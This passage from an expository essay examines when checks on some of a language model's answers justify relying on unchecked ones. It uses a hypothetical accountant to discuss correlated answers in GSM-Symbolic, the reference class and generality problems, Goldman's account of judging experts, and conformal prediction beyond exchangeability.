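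All of this assumes that leases belong to the same population as the procedures she checked. If the unchecked procedures are less familiar to the model, their average may be lower, and her checks don't support even 0.90. For example, no number of checks on GPT-4's sums in base ten could have revealed how badly it would do in base nine.

### How much 5,000 answers tell

Answers to instances of one procedure tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra one adds less information. Let p be the average accuracy and ρ the correlation between two answers to the same procedure. For m answers to one procedure, the variance of the share that are right is

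p(1 − p)/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the answers were independent, only the first part would remain. So m answers give as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For the Beta(1.8, 0.2) population, ρ is 1/3, which is also the difference in the table between the forecasts after one right answer and after one wrong answer.

GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions, 50 from each of 100 templates. With a correlation of 1/3 between answers to questions from the same template, the 5,000 answers carry as much information as 5,000/(1 + 49/3), or about 288, independent answers.

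| Instances per template | Answers from 100 templates | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 288 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 300 |

The total can exceed 300 only if more templates are added. If average accuracy is 90%, the standard error with 5,000 answers is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if the answers were independent.

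The correlation of 1/3 is only an illustration. In Kutakh's results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation between correct answers to an original problem and to its altered version is about 0.59. At that level, 5,000 answers would be worth about 170 independent ones. The estimate is rough because Haiku 4.5 made few errors, and they came from at most 100 templates.

These figures apply to grade-school problems in general. For the 100 templates alone, differences between templates aren't a source of error, and the standard error is about 0.35 points. Długosz and colleagues connect this distinction to the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Herbert Clark described in psychology in 1973. Researchers would test people on a particular list of words, find an effect, and claim it for the whole language, although it might hold only for those words. The mixed model that Długosz and colleagues use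 avoids this mistake.

How the accountant should use 50 checks depends on what she wants to know. One check on each of 50 procedures gives her 50 independent answers about the population. Ten checks on each of five procedures give her the equivalent of only 12.5 independent answers, but tell her much more about those five. She should concentrate her checks on a few common procedures if most of her unchecked answers use them, and spread her checks over many procedures if her unchecked answers are spread that way.

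### From checked instances to other instances

Suppose she has checked 20 loan calculations, found them all correct, and wants to rely on the others being correct at the rate of 0.991. Her argument has four premises besides the assumed population.

1. The unchecked questions really do call for the procedure she checked.
2. Nothing else about them changes the model's chance of a right answer.
3. The model works under the same conditions on both sets of questions.
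4. Her checks catch the errors.

The experiments on hard perturbations and "unpuzzles" are the strongest evidence against assuming that a question that looks like a loan calculation really is one. A small edit can make the usual method wrong, and models often use it anyway. Suppose 2% of the questions that look like ordinary loans contain a condition that rules out the usual method, and the model gets all of those wrong. If none of the 20 questions she checked contained such a condition, her expected error rate rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. Further checks on ordinary loans could reduce the 0.9%, but not the added 2 points.

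She can test this premise without relying on the model by asking whether each unchecked question meets the conditions for the method. This is usually much quicker than redoing the calculation. But she has to know the conditions, and a client's file may leave out a fact she needs to tell whether they are met.

For recent models and short, common procedures, the experiments with new numbers mostly support the premise that other instances are equally likely to be right. The premise held less well when the original problems were in a model's training data, when the new numbers were much larger, and when the problems were at university level. It failed completely for GPT-4 on the problem about Alice's brother. The accountant can avoid most of these failures by spreading her 20 checks over the range of amounts and wordings in the real questions.

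The premise about working conditions is the easiest to satisfy, since she controls most of them, including the model's version, the tools it can use and the length of each session.

Someone who checks a model's answers by redoing the calculation and comparing only the results will catch wrong answers but miss invalid working behind right ones. A right answer with invalid working does no harm by itself, but it is poor evidence about the next instance, because a mistake that happened not to affect one answer may affect another.

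### From checked procedures to other procedures

The accountant has checked only loans, discounts and tax bands. To rely on answers about leases, she needs the leases to meet the same conditions. She also needs the unchecked procedures to come from the same population as the checked ones, and she must have checked enough different procedures to know what that population is like.

The experiments give little support for treating all derived answers as a single population. GPT-4 could usually decode a cipher with a shift of 3 but hardly ever one with a shift of 2. Wu and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy under ordinary and unusual rules, which helps to rank procedures by risk but doesn't give their error rates. Ruis and colleagues' influence scores also suggest that different kinds of reasoning problem depend on different training documents.

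The best evidence on the other side comes from o1, which nearly closed the gap between common and rare versions of several tasks. As models improve on everything, their procedures differ less in reliability. If every procedure in a population is at least 99% reliable, it hardly matters which ones she checks. But o1's gap returned on harder tasks, which are the ones she is most likely to leave unchecked.

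There is a middle option between assuming one population and assuming nothing. Fortini and Petrone describe a clinical trial in which several hospitals give patients the same treatment. The hospitals' names carry no information, so a statistician can treat their success rates as exchangeable. If the hospitals give different doses, that no longer makes sense, and the statistician should instead expect similar success rates at hospitals with similar doses. The accountant could use familiarity in the same way, sorting her procedures by how many textbooks and websites explain them and using the trend in accuracy to estimate the accuracy for leases. This works better if she has checked some procedures that are less familiar than leases. Otherwise she is assuming that the trend continues past the end of her data.

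Results from other procedures are most useful when there are few checks on the procedure of interest, and they add nothing once its own record is long enough. Fortini and Petrone show that including them can't make the forecast less accurate on average, as long as the model of how the procedures are related is right.

### What counts as one procedure

The accountant has so far treated loan calculations as one procedure. She could also count the calculations for loans with monthly payments, loans with a payment holiday and interest-only loans as two or three procedures, and her forecast depends on how many she counts. Philosophers discuss a closely related puzzle about knowledge.

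Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998) illustrate a problem for this theory in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Smith, who is good at identifying trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple outside. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate. But her process belongs to endlessly many types, such as seeing, identifying a tree from the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree from behind a solid obstruction (the window). These types differ greatly in reliability, and reliabilists need to explain which of them determines whether Smith's belief is justified.

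Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must choose types by a general principle instead of case by case, give sensible verdicts, and rest on the reliability of the process without bringing in some other test of good evidence. They argue that no proposal meets all three. Everyday types such as "a brief look" are too broad, since a brief look is enough to see that there is a tree but not to count its leaves. Scientific types are too numerous. A pot of water boiling at sea level is an instance of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling and of liquids boiling, and all these types are physically real.

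Making the types as narrow as possible doesn't help either. A type that includes only processes with exactly the same causes always produces the same belief. If that belief is a necessary truth, the type is perfectly reliable, however foolish the reasoning. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who counts the notches on an elm leaf, divides by a "tree number" of six, gets nine, and concludes from numerology that the tree is an elm. He will always be right, since only elms have that many notches.

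The question about the coat that costs 80 pounds after 20% off raises the same problem. A model that adds 20 pounds to 80 gets the right answer, 100, every time. The process is perfectly reliable for that one question, and its weakness shows only in a broader type that includes coats with other prices and discounts. This is a good reason to change the numbers, because a score on one fixed problem measures a type that is too narrow to be useful.

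The answer in front of the accountant is about a loan, contains a seven-digit number and is the 400th of a long session. Each of these features puts it in a class with its own success rate, and she needs to know which rate to use. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that it affects all the main interpretations of probability and that a probability is always relative to a class or condition. On this view the answer has no single chance of being right, but she still has to choose a class when she decides whether to check it.

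In *Algorithm and parameters*, Lyons (2019) proposes to identify a process by its algorithm, the detailed steps that lead from input to output, together with psychological variables that affect how the steps run. For a language model, the variables might include how much text came before the question. This proposal fits the experiments well in one respect, because it groups answers by what the model actually does, which can differ from the textbook method. GPT-4 may have reached its answers to two versions of the Alice problem by different routes, in which case Lyons's approach would count them as two types. But the accountant can't observe a model's algorithm. She can see only the model's written working, which is partial evidence of the algorithm.

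Another philosopher, James Beebe, proposed a statistical answer in 2004. Among processes that solve the same problem in the same way, the right type is the broadest one that nobody can divide into parts with different success rates. Critics replied that any type that produces both correct and incorrect answers can be divided into those two groups, so only perfectly reliable and perfectly unreliable types would be left.

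The accountant can avoid most of that objection by using only features she can see before she knows whether an answer is right, such as the size of the amounts, the length of the calculation or the presence of a payment holiday. She should split a group when its parts turn out to have clearly different error rates. With few checks she can't detect small differences, and very small groups leave her little data on each. The two-level model makes this less of a problem because its forecast is a weighted average of a group's own record and the population's average, with weights of n/(n + 2) and 2/(n + 2) in the Beta(1.8, 0.2) example. The group's own record has a weight of 60% after three checks and 91% after twenty.

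Philosophers disagree about who has to solve the generality problem. Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs a solution, while Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that the problem is specific to process reliabilism. The accountant faces it either way, because she is relying on a success rate. But she doesn't need to meet all of Conee and Feldman's conditions, because a grouping that predicts errors well is enough for her, even if no general principle lies behind it.

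### Judging an expert by the answers a novice can check

People already rely on answers they can't check when they consult a doctor or a lawyer. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could have good reason to trust one expert over another. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't tell whether it is true and exoteric if the novice can. An expert's past record seems unhelpful, since the novice couldn't judge those answers either.

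Goldman's solution is that the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, an ordinary person couldn't tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone whose predictions of this kind repeatedly turn out to be right must have some special knowledge or method. The same is true of a mechanic who can say which repair will fix an air-conditioning system. A novice can't judge the advice beforehand but can tell afterwards whether the system works. Lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation when there are thousands of possible answers.

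The accountant has similar opportunities. A tax calculation becomes easy to check when the tax office sends its own assessment, and a cash forecast becomes easy to check when the bank statement arrives. If she records the model's answers and compares them later, she builds a record of how accurate the model is on questions that were too hard to check when she asked them. Some answers are much easier to confirm than to find. Someone who can't solve the equation 15t³ − 32t² + 96t − 128 = 0 can put t = 1.552 into it and see that the left side is close to zero. This confirms the solution but not that the model set up the right equation.

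Goldman's argument also requires an inference from the questions a novice can check to the ones the novice can't. He defines an expert partly by the ability to answer new questions in a field, so a good record is evidence that the person can answer questions outside it. Most people accept this inference for human experts, since somebody who can solve hard accounting problems has usually mastered the easy ones. There is less reason to accept it for language models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did far better on riddles with a trick than on those without one. A model's success on a problem that people find hard is weak evidence that it will solve one they find easy.

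Goldman also discusses whether agreement among experts is evidence. A second opinion helps only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, and a second model agrees with 95% of its right answers. The value of that agreement depends on how often the second model agrees with the first model's wrong answers.

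| How often the second model repeats the first one's wrong answers | Chance that an answer both give is right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 93.4% |
| 95% | 90.0% |

In the last row, the second model is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector of the first, so its agreement adds no evidence that the first is right. The accountant can estimate how close two models come to this by taking answers from one that she knows are wrong and counting how often the other makes the same mistake.

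### When exchangeability fails

If she doesn't believe that her checked and unchecked answers are exchangeable, she has several options, each of which replaces exchangeability with some other assumption.

One way an evaluator can test a forecast is to hold out whole procedures. She makes the forecast from some of the procedures she has checked and sees how well it fits the others. If she holds out individual answers instead, every procedure will appear on both sides, and the forecast will look more accurate than it is. If she checks one answer from each of thirty procedures and all are right, the average error rate on new procedures could still be as high as about 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level, whereas thirty right answers to a single procedure would not set even that limit.

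Holding out procedures at random still assumes that the unchecked procedures are like the checked ones. To test whether her forecast holds for less familiar procedures, she could base it on the common procedures she has checked and hold out the rarest. This assumes that her common and rare checked procedures differ in familiarity about as much as the checked and unchecked ones do. She would also have to do at least a few difficult checks.

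Another option is to measure the accuracy drop for one kind of case and apply it to another. Suppose answers about ordinary loans are right 98% of the time, and answers about loans under unusual contracts 93% of the time. Answers about ordinary leases are right 90% of the time, but she has no checked answers about unusual leases. If she subtracts the same 5 points, she estimates 85% accuracy for unusual leases. If she assumes instead that unusual contracts multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor, she estimates 71%. Her data on loans fit both assumptions equally well. The experiments also give little reason to expect a constant drop in either percentage points or odds. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 were almost equally good at sums in base ten but lost very different amounts of accuracy in base nine.

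Reweighting is safer when the checked and unchecked questions are of the same kinds but in different proportions. Suppose 40 of her 50 checks involved small amounts, with 39 right, and 10 involved large amounts, with 8 right. Her overall accuracy is 94%. If half of the unchecked questions involve large amounts, a better forecast is the average of 97.5% and 80%, or about 89%. Statisticians call this a correction for covariate shift. It assumes that she knows the proportions and that accuracy on small amounts, and on large ones, is the same in both groups, and it can't help with a kind of question she has never checked.

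A fourth approach bounds the damage that a failure of exchangeability can do. It builds on conformal prediction, which puts a margin of error around any model's answers. Someone who has checked 50 answers records how far each was from the right one and takes the 46th smallest of these errors. If the answers are exchangeable, the next one will be within that distance of the truth at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over all the samples she might have drawn, so the rate can be below 90% for an unlucky sample.

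Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show how far the 90% can fall. They give each checked case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Coverage is how often the margin of error includes the truth. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the cases would change if checked case i and the new case swapped places. It is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the distributions before and after it do not overlap. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two cases.

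Suppose 40 of the accountant's checks are on cases very like the new one, with dᵢ = 0.04, and the other 10 are on rather different cases, with dᵢ = 0.6. With equal weights, the loss is at most (40 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.6)/51, or about 15 points, so the 90% could fall to 75%. If she gives the 10 different cases no weight, the loss is at most 1.6/41, or about 4 points, but she has fewer cases to work with and will usually get a wider margin of error. If she was aiming for 99%, even a 4-point loss is large, because it would allow five times as many errors.

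Barber and colleagues tested the method on electricity data from Australia, where conditions changed over two and a half years. The target coverage was 90%. The ordinary method achieved 85.2%, and a version that gave more weight to recent data achieved 89.0%. After they shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, the ordinary method achieved 89.9%. They also forecast voting changes in the rest of the United States from counties in the Eastern time zone, which are among the first to report, and the ordinary method's coverage was only 74.3%. The accountant who checks the first 50 answers to come in has the same kind of sample as those early counties.

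Recent data should also get more weight after a provider replaces its model. If each check has 0.98 times the weight of the one after it, and the replacement happened k checks ago, coverage falls by at most 0.98ᵏ, provided that the cases are independent and nothing else has changed. This limit is about 36 percentage points after 50 checks on the new model and about 5 after 150.

The bound holds without any assumption about how the cases are related, but it is useful only if the distances are small. The accountant can't measure the distances for answers she hasn't checked, so she has to judge them from what she knows about the questions and the model. Barber and colleagues leave open whether data could ever show that the loss is small in a particular case. They add that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance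 to the earlier ones. If the accountant has checked only loans and the new question is about a rare kind of lease, the distances could all be close to 1, and the bound would then allow the model to be wrong every time.
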